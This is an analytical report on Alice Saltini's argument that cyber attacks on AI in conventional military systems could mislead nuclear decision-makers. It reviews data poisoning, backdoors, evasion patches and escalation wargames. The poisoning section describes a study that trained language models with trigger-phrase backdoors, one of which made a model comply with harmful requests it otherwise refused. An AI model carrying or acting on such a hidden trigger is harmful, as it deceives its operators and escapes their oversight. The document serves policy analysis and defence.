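# Alice Saltini on cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems and the risk of nuclear escalation

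## What the 2024 commentary argues

Alice Saltini (2024) argues in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that a government can keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of nuclear command and still face a nuclear risk from AI. Armed forces use AI in conventional weapons, logistics and intelligence, and some of those systems supply information to people who make nuclear decisions or advise on them. An adversary who tampers with the AI in such a system could mislead those people without breaking into a nuclear system.

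The European Leadership Network (ELN), a pan-European non-governmental organisation that works on security policy, published the commentary of about 1,500 words on 19 March 2024. Saltini writes for Western defence establishments about attacks by their adversaries. She presents no data or wargame of her own, and she describes each example in a sentence or two, without naming a crisis, giving an order of events or estimating how likely they are. The commentary is therefore a hypothesis about how a nuclear crisis could start, and most of the evidence for or against it has to come from other sources.

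The hypothesis matters because governments have mostly made promises about something else, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, report that the American and Chinese leaders affirmed the need for human control over that decision in November 2024. A leader can have full control over the decision and still base it on false information. A 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States is somewhat broader. It covers human involvement in actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as quoted in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025). "Informing" could be read to include intelligence systems, but it doesn't have to be.

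### Nuclear command and the systems around it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of attack, support its decisions on nuclear use and carry its orders. Saltini (2023) describes the main parts in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. Early-warning systems use radar, sonar and infrared sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space to detect an attack, raise the alarm and identify the type of attack. Communication links carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. Decision-support systems process signals data, suggest courses of action and offer leaders a choice of targets.

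During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including parts of launch planning, missile guidance and the handling of radar data. These systems were rule-based, meaning that engineers wrote down what the machine should do in each situation. They proved prone to false alarms, and both countries concluded that officers had to check the output. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the early-warning technology now in service as semi-automated. Saltini is worried about deep learning, in which a network of artificial neurons picks up patterns from examples instead of following written rules. Even the network's developers struggle to explain why it produced a given output.

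A nuclear-adjacent system sits outside NC3, but its output can reach or influence nuclear decisions. Suppose a drone photographs a road near an adversary's missile base. A classifier, a model trained to sort images into categories, labels one vehicle as a mobile missile launcher. An intelligence platform combines that label with radar tracks and intercepted signals to assess what the adversary's forces are doing. Staff officers rely on this assessment when they warn their leaders that launchers are leaving the base. If the vehicle was actually a fuel truck, everyone and everything inside NC3 may still have worked correctly. The error came from the classifier, whose owners may never have thought of it as a nuclear system.

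Saltini describes an attacker altering drone imagery to disguise a mobile launcher. She also describes compromised surveillance systems that feed nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and give leaders a false impression of an imminent threat. She does not connect the two examples, and the first does not lead to the second, because disguising a launcher hides a real threat while a false alarm signals one that does not exist. The same channel could, however, carry either error.

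Links of this sort are part of official planning in at least one country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a US Department of Defense strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Of the strategy's three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", AI belongs mainly to the second, where it takes in, organises and analyses information to speed up a commander's decisions. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the same plan. This is good evidence that designers mean to connect conventional and nuclear information systems, but much weaker evidence that a corrupted label could get all the way through them, since that depends on the checks along the route.

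The boundary of NC3 is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Saltini counts intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance among the uses of AI in the NC3 domain in her 2023 report, but places some intelligence platforms outside the NC3 architecture in her 2025 brief. The drone classifier could fall on either side. A government that promised to keep AI out of NC3 would have to define which systems belong to NC3 before anyone could tell what the promise covered. A narrow definition would leave out many of the systems that concern Saltini.

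### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

Saltini most fears "inadvertent or accidental escalation" in an already unstable situation. She does not define the terms in the commentary, but she did in a note to the 2023 report, which refers readers to a 2008 RAND Corporation study of escalation. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not mean to escalate. For example, a state moves its launchers into the forest to protect them, and its rival mistakes the move for preparation to fire. Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody intended, such as a sensor fault that produces a launch warning.

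On these definitions, most of what the commentary describes is inadvertent escalation. The attacker means to corrupt the data and the victim means to respond to what the data show, but neither wants a nuclear crisis. An accident in the strict sense would require something more, such as malicious code spreading into a system its makers never targeted. One case Saltini raises fits neither term because it would be deliberate. A state whose conventional defences have failed might consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort. The distinction matters in practice because better engineering can make malfunctions rarer but does little to stop two governments from misreading each other.

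### The argument in order

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI gives attackers ways into a military system that older equipment does not have, and defences lag behind.
2. Adversaries have reason to look for these weaknesses, because attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one. Saltini thinks that some are probably trying already.
3. The effects can reach nuclear decisions. AI-enabled intelligence and surveillance systems feed NC3, so corrupted output could lead a government to see a threat that does not exist or to misunderstand what a rival is doing.
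4. States should therefore measure what a successful attack on each system could lead to, limit their use of AI accordingly, and leave it out of critical NC3 functions altogether.

Saltini states as fact that AI systems are vulnerable and says it is "beyond a doubt" that adversaries are interested in exploiting this, but she uses "could" and "might" when discussing nuclear consequences. Her caution seems right, since she offers the least evidence for the link between a corrupted conventional system and a nuclear decision. That link also distinguishes the commentary from a general warning about military cyber security.

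Saltini wants no AI at all in critical NC3 functions, and says that this "should go without saying". For conventional systems, she accepts that AI is coming and asks for caution, metrics and human oversight. A critic could fairly ask why conventional systems should get the milder treatment if they can also set off a nuclear crisis. Saltini does not address this. One answer is that the conventional category is enormous, and a logistics planner with no connection to nuclear decisions hardly needs the same rule as a launch-warning system. But the whole policy then depends on correctly identifying which conventional systems do have such a connection.

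In March 2024, Saltini wrote that nuclear-weapon states were hesitant to put AI into critical NC3 functions. That premise is now dated. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was describing the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way, without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. This does not weaken Saltini's argument, which was about what could go wrong even if states held back. But a government may now have to deal with AI both inside and outside NC3, with one model's output becoming another's input.

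### From the 2023 report to the 2025 brief

The commentary considers how AI in auxiliary systems, meaning those without a direct link to command and control, could affect critical NC3 functions, a question Saltini had left open four months earlier. Her November 2023 report asked what happens when the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) put AI into NC3 itself. ELN commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, Saltini examined open American documents, and experts from all five countries met in two workshops. She found that all five states see value in AI for early warning, intelligence and decision support, and that the open record points to agreement against fully automating nuclear decisions. She also found that the use of AI in auxiliary systems "is scarcely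 debated", least of all its possible effect on critical NC3 functions.

That report already discussed both cyber attacks and conventional AI, but Saltini had not yet combined them into the 2024 argument. She treated cyber attack mainly as a danger for AI inside NC3. She worried that conventional AI might work too well, helping one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces. The weaker state might then adopt a launch-on-warning posture and fire on a signal of incoming missiles instead of waiting for them to land. The commentary argues instead that conventional AI is dangerous because an adversary can use a cyber attack to make it fail.

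The responses to these two dangers can conflict. Making a surveillance model more robust against tampering reduces the risk Saltini describes in 2024, but it could increase the one she described in 2023, because a rival with mobile launchers has more to fear from a surveillance system that is hard to fool. In the commentary, Saltini calls for research into stronger cyber defences but does not discuss this tension.

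Her later work builds on the claim about systems outside NC3. In December 2024 Saltini and Pan argued that promises of human control are not enough and that states should set limits on the risk from AI in nuclear command "and adjacent systems". A month later, in *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0*, Saltini (2025) made the point most strongly, writing that because conventional and nuclear systems are entangled, AI in conventional applications "will inevitably influence nuclear decision-making". In March 2024 she had described this only as a possibility. She supported the stronger claim with no new case or data, citing only an issue brief from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. In the next sentence she concedes that the full consequences are still hard to assess. The claim is much easier to accept if "influence" means some effect on what leaders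 know than if it means a push towards nuclear use.

In a policy brief of February 2025, first written for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Saltini repeats the cyber claim almost unchanged. She argues that AI systems are more open to attack than traditional platforms, in ways that give hackers new routes to sensitive military information, and that defences are inadequate. But she now lists cyber weakness as one of four limitations of advanced AI, next to unreliability, opacity and misalignment (when a model's behaviour departs from what its users want). She also warns that malfunctions, as well as deliberate attacks, could spill over from intelligence platforms and conventional systems into NC3. This broader argument makes the original focus on hackers look somewhat narrow, because a nuclear-adjacent system could mislead leaders with no adversary involved.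 The brief also covers arms control verification, where faulty or manipulated data could make a state that is keeping to an agreement appear to be breaking it.

Other analysts have since examined the same problem. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, assess the nuclear risk from AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons separately from the risk of AI in NC3. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* includes a warning that AI across NC3 "and beyond" may create false confidence in the information that leaders see. The gap that Saltini noticed in 2023 has therefore narrowed. The specialists' agreement that the risk is plausible lends it some support, but they are reasoning from much the same limited public information about nuclear systems.

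Saltini was research coordinator at the European Leadership Network (ELN) when the 2023 report came out and, according to ELN, a policy fellow there around the time of the commentary. ELN's profile page *Alice Saltini* now lists her as Senior Research Lead at the Rhode Island School of Design, a non-resident expert on AI at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and a research fellow at the University of Pisa.

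In 2026 she returned to the subject, though apparently not in print, as a panellist on "Nuclear Bombs and Bots", an episode of the European Leadership Network's podcast *Ok, Doomer!* released on 11 August 2026. According to the episode description, the hosts asked whether attention to the risks of new technologies crowds out their possible benefits for nuclear weapons systems, and how important it is to train military personnel to recognise and challenge the biases that growing use of AI brings. The second question is relevant to the drone example because an officer who has learned to doubt a classifier's label is one of the few checks that can stop a bad image from leading to a warning to leaders.

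## How an adversary could attack the AI in a military system

Computer security specialists sort attacks by what they damage. An integrity attack makes a system produce wrong output, a confidentiality attack extracts secrets from it, and an availability attack stops it from working when needed. Saltini uses these three classes in the commentary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses them too, but with the term "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". Saltini calls integrity attacks the most common but gives no count. They also matter most to her argument, because an officer may act on a wrong answer without noticing the failure that a missing answer would reveal.

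### Data poisoning

A classifier learns from labelled examples. If an attacker adds photographs of missile launchers labelled "fuel truck" to the training data, the model may learn to label launchers as fuel trucks and keep doing so after it is deployed. The attacker needs control over part of the training data but doesn't need access to the finished system.

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and its owners will usually notice when they measure its accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor ties the wrong answer to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The poisoned model labels ordinary images just as a clean one would, so tests on those images don't reveal the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model gives the label the attacker chose. The attacker therefore needs access to the training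 data and, later, to whatever the camera sees. Owners can screen training data for examples that look out of place, but Vassilev and colleagues report that screening works better against large amounts of poisoned data than against small, stealthy additions.

An attacker can poison a language model with a small number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every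 model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

This supports Saltini on how much poisoned data an attacker needs, but provides little evidence about how an attacker would get it into a military system's training data. Placing 250 images in a classified collection would be harder than placing 250 documents on the public web. The study also covers language models, and an image detector may behave differently. Any operator would notice a model producing gibberish, but the team also planted a more covert backdoor at a later stage of training, which made a model comply with harmful requests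 that it otherwise refused. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another of the backdoors.

A classified system could still depend on public data. Organisations increasingly build on other organisations' models, so a secret system could contain a commercial model trained on the open web.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, but they list real cases involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from material that outsiders sent in. A military classifier retrained on new surveillance images would share some of this weakness, because the adversary chooses what to place in view of the cameras.

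### Evasion and the hidden launcher

An evasion attack changes the model's input without changing the model. If x is the list of pixel values in an image and f(x) is the model's answer, the attacker looks for a small change d such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x). "Small" usually means that a person would still recognise the object. One explanation for why such changes exist is that models rely on patterns that predict the right label in training but mean nothing to people. An attacker can disturb those patterns in an image of a launcher while it still looks like a launcher to a person.

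An adversary could disguise the missile launcher in Saltini's example in two ways. They could alter the image after the drone's camera has taken it, which requires access to the drone's data link or the network behind it. Or they could alter the launcher itself with paint or stickers. That requires no network access, but the change has to fool the AI at different distances and angles and in different weather and light. Saltini's wording, "modifying drone imagery data", suggests the first method.

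Patches designed to fool object detectors work much better digitally than in print, at least in the tests that Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) describe in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study. The researchers printed patches with patterns computed to confuse three detectors, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors. Digital versions of the patches cut detection to nearly zero. The printed ones disrupted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that at realistic surveillance distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a mobile launcher to carry.

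They added that even a patch with a 99% success rate would let the detector identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. That figure seems too favourable to the defender. It appears to treat each frame, at 30 frames a second, as an independent 1% chance of detection, but neighbouring frames look almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

These were 2022 patches on one Jeep, and the researchers warn that results depend on the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe ways to keep patterns effective when the angle or viewpoint changes, so 100 feet is not a fixed limit. Resolution is harder to overcome, because a pattern cannot work if the camera cannot resolve it.

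A second sensor makes hiding harder. A printed pattern has no effect on synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and works at night. The RAND team simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and a detector's score on a standard measure of precision fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. The reflectors would also show up as bright spots and prompt a closer look. Comparing the outputs of separate systems looks safer than combining sensors inside one model, since Vassilev and colleagues report that training on several kinds of data does not by itself make a model robust.

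If the attack works, the operator sees an empty road. In RAND's scenario, there is too much footage for people to watch, so they review only what the AI flags. A person would therefore check a false launcher but not a hidden one. Zhang and colleagues say that how soon anyone notices depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often somebody spot-checks the system. They studied only hiding and left decoys for later work, which is a serious omission for nuclear risk because a decoy could cause a false alarm.

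### Confidentiality attacks

In a confidentiality attack, the adversary extracts information about a model or its training data, without needing to alter anything. It may steal the model's files, or send the model many inputs and study the answers. From the answers it can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training data, what the data were like overall, or roughly how the model behaves. The operator sees a system working normally, though the logs may show an odd pattern of queries. An outsider cannot query a classifier on a closed military network, so the adversary is more likely to get the information through theft, a captured drone or a careless supplier.

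Saltini argues that such knowledge helps an attacker find ways to fool the system later. Vassilev and colleagues agree that extracting a model is often a step towards another attack. It is less obvious how much the knowledge helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time, then attacked it. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%, while one who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute to practise on, cut it to 18%.

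Secrecy gave the defender an advantage of only ten percentage points. But the images were small and simple, and the uninformed attacker had to assemble a comparable data set, which is much easier for photographs of everyday objects than for another country's radar images. The experiment suggests that a defender shouldn't count on secrecy to make a weak model safe, but not that secrecy is worthless. The researchers recommend protecting training data and model parameters first.

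### Availability attacks

In Saltini's example, an adversary disables the AI that manages logistics and supply chains, so that supplies run short at a critical time. She says the adversary could use ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, or denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic. Both usually require access to the network or at least a way to reach it, and the operator notices because the system stops. She acknowledges that these attacks are not unique to AI.

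Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that use inputs designed to make a model consume so much time or energy that other users have to wait, and poisoning attacks that ruin a model's accuracy. Either could look like an ordinary fault to a logistics officer. But logistics may be an unlikely target. Kunertova (2026) rates the chance of an adversary attacking NATO's AI for predictive maintenance as comparatively low in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

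### What it costs to harden a model

Saltini writes that making AI resilient often worsens its performance, and that fixing one weakness may worsen another. Both claims are fairly well supported.

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model during training and add the altered examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. This makes the model harder to fool but usually less accurate on normal images, and training takes more computation. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input and takes the model's most likely answer. It can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but only for some inputs, and it also reduces accuracy. Mathematical verification avoids guesswork but is hard to apply to large networks. As of 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still called robustness without loss of accuracy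 an open problem. They also describe how one team got past 13 published defences, which is a reason to distrust a defence that only its inventors have tested.

RAND's small experiments found drawbacks in two defenses. Scrambling the pixels of every image before the model saw it blunted the attacks but cut the model's accuracy by 20%. Splitting the training data three ways, so that a spare model could replace a stolen one, left each model weaker and made evasion easier, much as Saltini warned. Under attack by someone with no inside knowledge, those models scored 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

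Whether hardening is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an adversary alters a share p of the images, and hardening raises the error rate on normal images by a and lowers it on altered ones by b. Total errors fall only if p × b > (1 − p) × a. If, as an invented example, a is 5 percentage points and b is 50, more than one image in eleven must be altered for hardening to reduce total errors. The real share in peacetime is surely far lower, so a buyer who simply counts errors will prefer the unhardened model. But counting errors is the wrong measure for a nuclear-adjacent system, because one falsely detected launcher in a crisis could matter more than thousands of routine mistakes.

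### How easy and cheap the attacks are

Saltini is probably right that attacking an AI system often costs less than building one, but an adversary trying to hide a launcher would compare attacking the model with simpler options, such as putting the launcher in a barn. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implied, and that cheaper and more practical methods were often available. In a test on speaker recognition, a sophisticated attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was built to fool transcription rather than speaker recognition, but lowering the sampling rate required no knowledge of the model.

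Later evidence from civilian systems also suggests that attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, mostly simple cropping, masking and blurring. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise argues that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker already has access.

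That proviso matters because classified networks keep most people out, though not everyone. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached Iranian centrifuges on a network cut off from the internet, and the 2020 SolarWinds hack, as an example of the danger from insecure contractors. Analysts generally attribute both operations to states. The RAND team notes that an attacker with that kind of access can do much more than edit pictures, some of it more destructive.

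The attackers on Saltini's list are not equally plausible. Russia and China have the resources for a long operation against a military network or its suppliers. North Korea has experience in espionage and theft, which could help it steal a model. Non-state groups are the least plausible, because the low barriers she describes apply mainly to systems that outsiders can reach. Her evidence for all of them comes from other kinds of cyber operation, such as election interference and financial crime. It shows general capability and hostile intent, but includes no attack on a military AI model.

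AI may be making it easier to break into military systems. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), from the US military academy at West Point, describes models that automate the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of code and phishing messages, and such tools have since become far more capable. They find ordinary software flaws, which are mistakes in code that let an intruder in and that a programmer can correct. A classifier's tendency to misread certain patterns comes from its training instead, and exists even if all the code is correct. Better tools for finding software flaws therefore help an attacker who wants to hide a launcher by altering the digital imagery, but not one who uses paint. Defenders can use the same tools, and the advantage on a given network probably depends on how fast its owners install fixes, which may be slow on old military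 equipment.

### Whether the vulnerabilities are new

Saltini thinks AI creates new ways into a military system. Kunertova thinks the vulnerabilities are the same in kind as existing cyber risks, but the consequences are more serious because forces that depend on AI to see and decide have more to lose when someone interferes with it.

Saltini and Kunertova disagree less than it sounds, since Kunertova also writes that adding AI exposes existing systems to attacks on the model itself, which is most of what Saltini means. Kunertova treats poisoned data and stolen models as new targets for familiar hacking. *Hacking AI*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives better reasons for calling these attacks new: developers often cannot patch a model as they would patch software, and some attacks need little or no access to the victim's network. Harvard's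 Belfer Center gives the example of a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. RAND's researchers say that updating a model against one known attack is often trivial, but the update removes only one pattern, and the model remains generally susceptible.

Saltini and Kunertova differ over what to do. In the future Kunertova finds most plausible, disciplined cyber security and a resilient power supply keep the risks manageable. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, offers some support, calling strong cyber defence the first line against probably most adversarial attacks. Such defence would stop an intruder from editing drone imagery, but it would not stop a decoy or a painted vehicle from fooling the AI. Saltini is right that AI needs its own defences against those.

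Kunertova's other finding is that people are the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing hardware last. People fall for phishing, trust machines too readily and lose skills they no longer practise. The ranking is informed opinion, based on interviews and a closed workshop rather than measured attacks. The same experts thought the most likely hostile acts were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They did not list subtle changes to pixels. This does not contradict Saltini, since an attacker may reach the training data by phishing a contractor, but it suggests that an adversary would target the contractor long before trying a technical attack on the model itself.

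## How a compromised system could lead to nuclear escalation

Saltini describes four ways a successful attack on a military AI system could lead to a nuclear crisis. False surveillance data could make a threat seem imminent. The ability to deceive could tempt one side to strike first. Conventional defences could collapse and leave a state with few non-nuclear options. Many small uses of AI could also combine in ways nobody foresaw. Each path leads to a crisis only if several conditions all hold.

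Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, made the indirect argument five years earlier. They thought machine learning was more likely to enter peripheral systems than NC3 itself, such as satellites that relay images, simulators for testing strategies and the networks that bring officials their news. They had two worries about systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. These systems get less security scrutiny because people often don't think of them as nuclear. An attacker may also mistake one for a purely conventional target, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear forces.

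Avin and Amadae admitted that it is "not always easy to chart a scenario" in which a compromised peripheral system leads to an unauthorised launch. Saltini's scenario is somewhat easier to chart because it requires only that a leader be misinformed.

### A false picture of an imminent threat

For the first pathway, an attacker must make a surveillance system report a threat that does not exist. The report must then hold up against other sources, which is the step most likely to fail. Officers must pass it to leaders who believe it, and those leaders must respond in a way that alarms the rival. Both sides must then keep alarming each other until one fires because it expects to be hit first.

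*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) explains that for most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch depended on a few satellites. The United States now uses many sensors of different kinds, so an attacker would need a separate way into each kind, and software that compares the sensors can discard a reading that disagrees with the others. But sometimes only one sensor can see the thing in question, and sensors from a single manufacturer may share a flaw.

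The bigger exception is the data centre where all the feeds come together, since an intruder there could change the combined picture. Schneider considers this more dangerous than cutting a centre's power or communications, which usually have backups. Operators who discover one manipulation may also stop trusting everything else on their screens. Schneider derives all this from network theory and has not tested it on a real warning system.

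Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are in a stand-off over a border region. A's drones watch the bases where B keeps its mobile missile launchers. Someone has poisoned the training data of A's image classifier. One night, while B's launchers are still in their sheds, the classifier misidentifies a dozen fuel trucks on the road as launchers dispersing.

An image analyst could stop the report first. The tampering changed the model but not the images, so an analyst who opens them may see fuel trucks. That depends on image quality and how long the analyst looks. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, cites reports that Israeli personnel using the targeting system Lavender sometimes took only 20 seconds to verify a target, although the reports come from six unnamed intelligence officers and remain largely unverified.

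If the analyst passes the report on, the staff who combine intelligence could still stop it. Launchers on the move should show up on radar and probably cause radio traffic. A radar image showing the launchers still in their sheds would disprove the report. Radio silence is weaker evidence, because a force that wants to hide also keeps quiet. The radar check adds little if the radar software was trained on labels from the same classifier.

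One of the workshops behind Saltini's 2023 report gives some idea of how officers would weigh information like this. Experts played two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Saltini reports that many players fell back on traditional systems for both early warning and data analysis. They trusted AI more when it agreed with what they already believed, and younger players seemed more willing to trust it in general. Players also wanted separate warning systems that did not rely on the same data.

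These are qualitative observations without counts or a comparison group, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction would be. In the example, an officer who goes back to older sources will probably catch the error, while one who already expects B to attack may accept the report because it fits that expectation.

Suppose the warning reaches A's leaders anyway. It reports launchers leaving a base, not missiles in flight, so the leaders probably have hours instead of minutes. They can wait for another satellite pass or telephone B, although B would deny a dispersal whether or not it was happening. The dangerous choice is to raise A's alert level and disperse A's own launchers, which looks prudent. B then sees a real alert with no visible cause and disperses its launchers too. The false report only has to go undetected until that point, because every independent source then confirms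 it and nobody has much reason to look for a mistake.

A second weakness in the example is that Saltini doesn't say who would want the false alarm. B has little to gain from convincing A that B is about to attack. B might want to look ready without exposing its launchers, or a third party might want a war between the two. An attack meant to hide launchers might also have gone wrong.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered the live missile-warning display of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) by mistake, according to a declassified report published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The staff could not tell at once that the attack it showed was false, so they began alerting and verification procedures, and the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference.

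The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, and NORAD took eight minutes to reach its assessment, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display unmistakably showed the pattern of an all-out attack and did not look like a local glitch. In an older account, the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the warning reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to call President Carter when it proved false, but that part of the story is in doubt.

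The 1979 case supports Saltini's point that trained staff can fail to recognise realistic false data by looking at it. It also shows that checking the data against other sources can expose the error within minutes. But nobody was trying to corrupt the sources NORAD used, and there was no stand-off with Moscow to make an attack seem likely. Schneider finds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, both in history and in wargames, which is reassuring but rests on few real cases.

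Better AI surveillance might prevent more misunderstandings than it causes. Su and colleagues note that AI could detect an attack or unusual activity sooner, giving leaders more time, and Saltini herself wrote in 2023 that faster analysis could make a crisis less ambiguous. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the same point about new technologies in general. In the example, a second, uncompromised model that compared the drone images with radar data would probably have caught the mistake.

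This is a good objection to any claim that AI surveillance raises the overall risk. To show that, Saltini would need to compare it with older systems. The first pathway still holds in a narrower form, because an attacker can wait for a stand-off to cause an error, whereas ordinary errors happen in calm periods too.

### The temptation to strike first

Saltini writes that deceiving systems that indirectly affect NC3 could give the attacker an advantage, "tempting one side to consider pre-emptive strikes". She doesn't say which side. Her next words, about countering "perceived threats", fit the victim slightly better, but she could also mean the attacker.

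To launch a nuclear strike, the attacker must believe that the deception will last through the strike and that the strike will destroy enough of the rival's nuclear forces to make retaliation bearable. The second belief is the less plausible one, because misleading an intelligence platform does not stop a submarine from firing. The victim must notice or suspect the deception, conclude that it may soon lose the ability to retaliate, and then take the least plausible step, deciding that firing now is better than waiting.

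The best evidence on both comes from a wargame described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which 580 players in 115 teams played between 2018 and 2020. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly gave each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and a vulnerability meant the neighbour could do the same to them. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a disputed region. In the second, which 97 teams played, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

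| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages for the second imply that about eight teams did, all of them among the 50 that had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, all eight would be in that group by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The exploit therefore probably made nuclear use more likely, but eight teams are too few to estimate by how much.

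The exploit seems to have made players overconfident. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on a cyber attack against its NC3, often combined with conventional attacks such as air strikes. Almost a third of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

Vulnerability, by contrast, mostly discouraged nuclear use. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that it restrained their use of nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. However, some teams responded by handing launch authority to lower commanders or by automating it. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on NC3 succeeded. Such measures leave fewer people to question a false alarm, although they do not start a war themselves.

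The game therefore supports the version in which the attacker strikes first and is evidence against the version in which the victim does. Neither result applies neatly to Saltini's case, because the exploit in the game disabled launch control itself, a far more severe effect than deceiving an intelligence platform. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made it a worst case. Teams also made only one move in each scenario and had no live opponent.

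The two states were also equals, and a weaker one might behave differently. Schneider thinks "a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system would be enough to make North Korea strike first. She points to the country's 2022 nuclear law, which threatens a pre-emptive nuclear strike if North Korea judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is near. The law makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that North Korea would strike first if its systems were compromised, though such threats are also meant to deter.

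Research on cyber conflict gives another reason to doubt that a victim would strike. Schneider reviews collections of real incidents, studies of cyber operations in conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. Cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises, and sometimes they calmed a crisis. Researchers suggest this is because such operations do little physical damage, are hard to sustain and provoke less anger than bombs.

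That research is about how states react to being hacked. In the first pathway, the leaders don't know anyone has hacked them and think they are reacting to missile launchers, so the research provides little evidence about what they would do. It also provides little evidence about what a state would do if its defences had actually collapsed.

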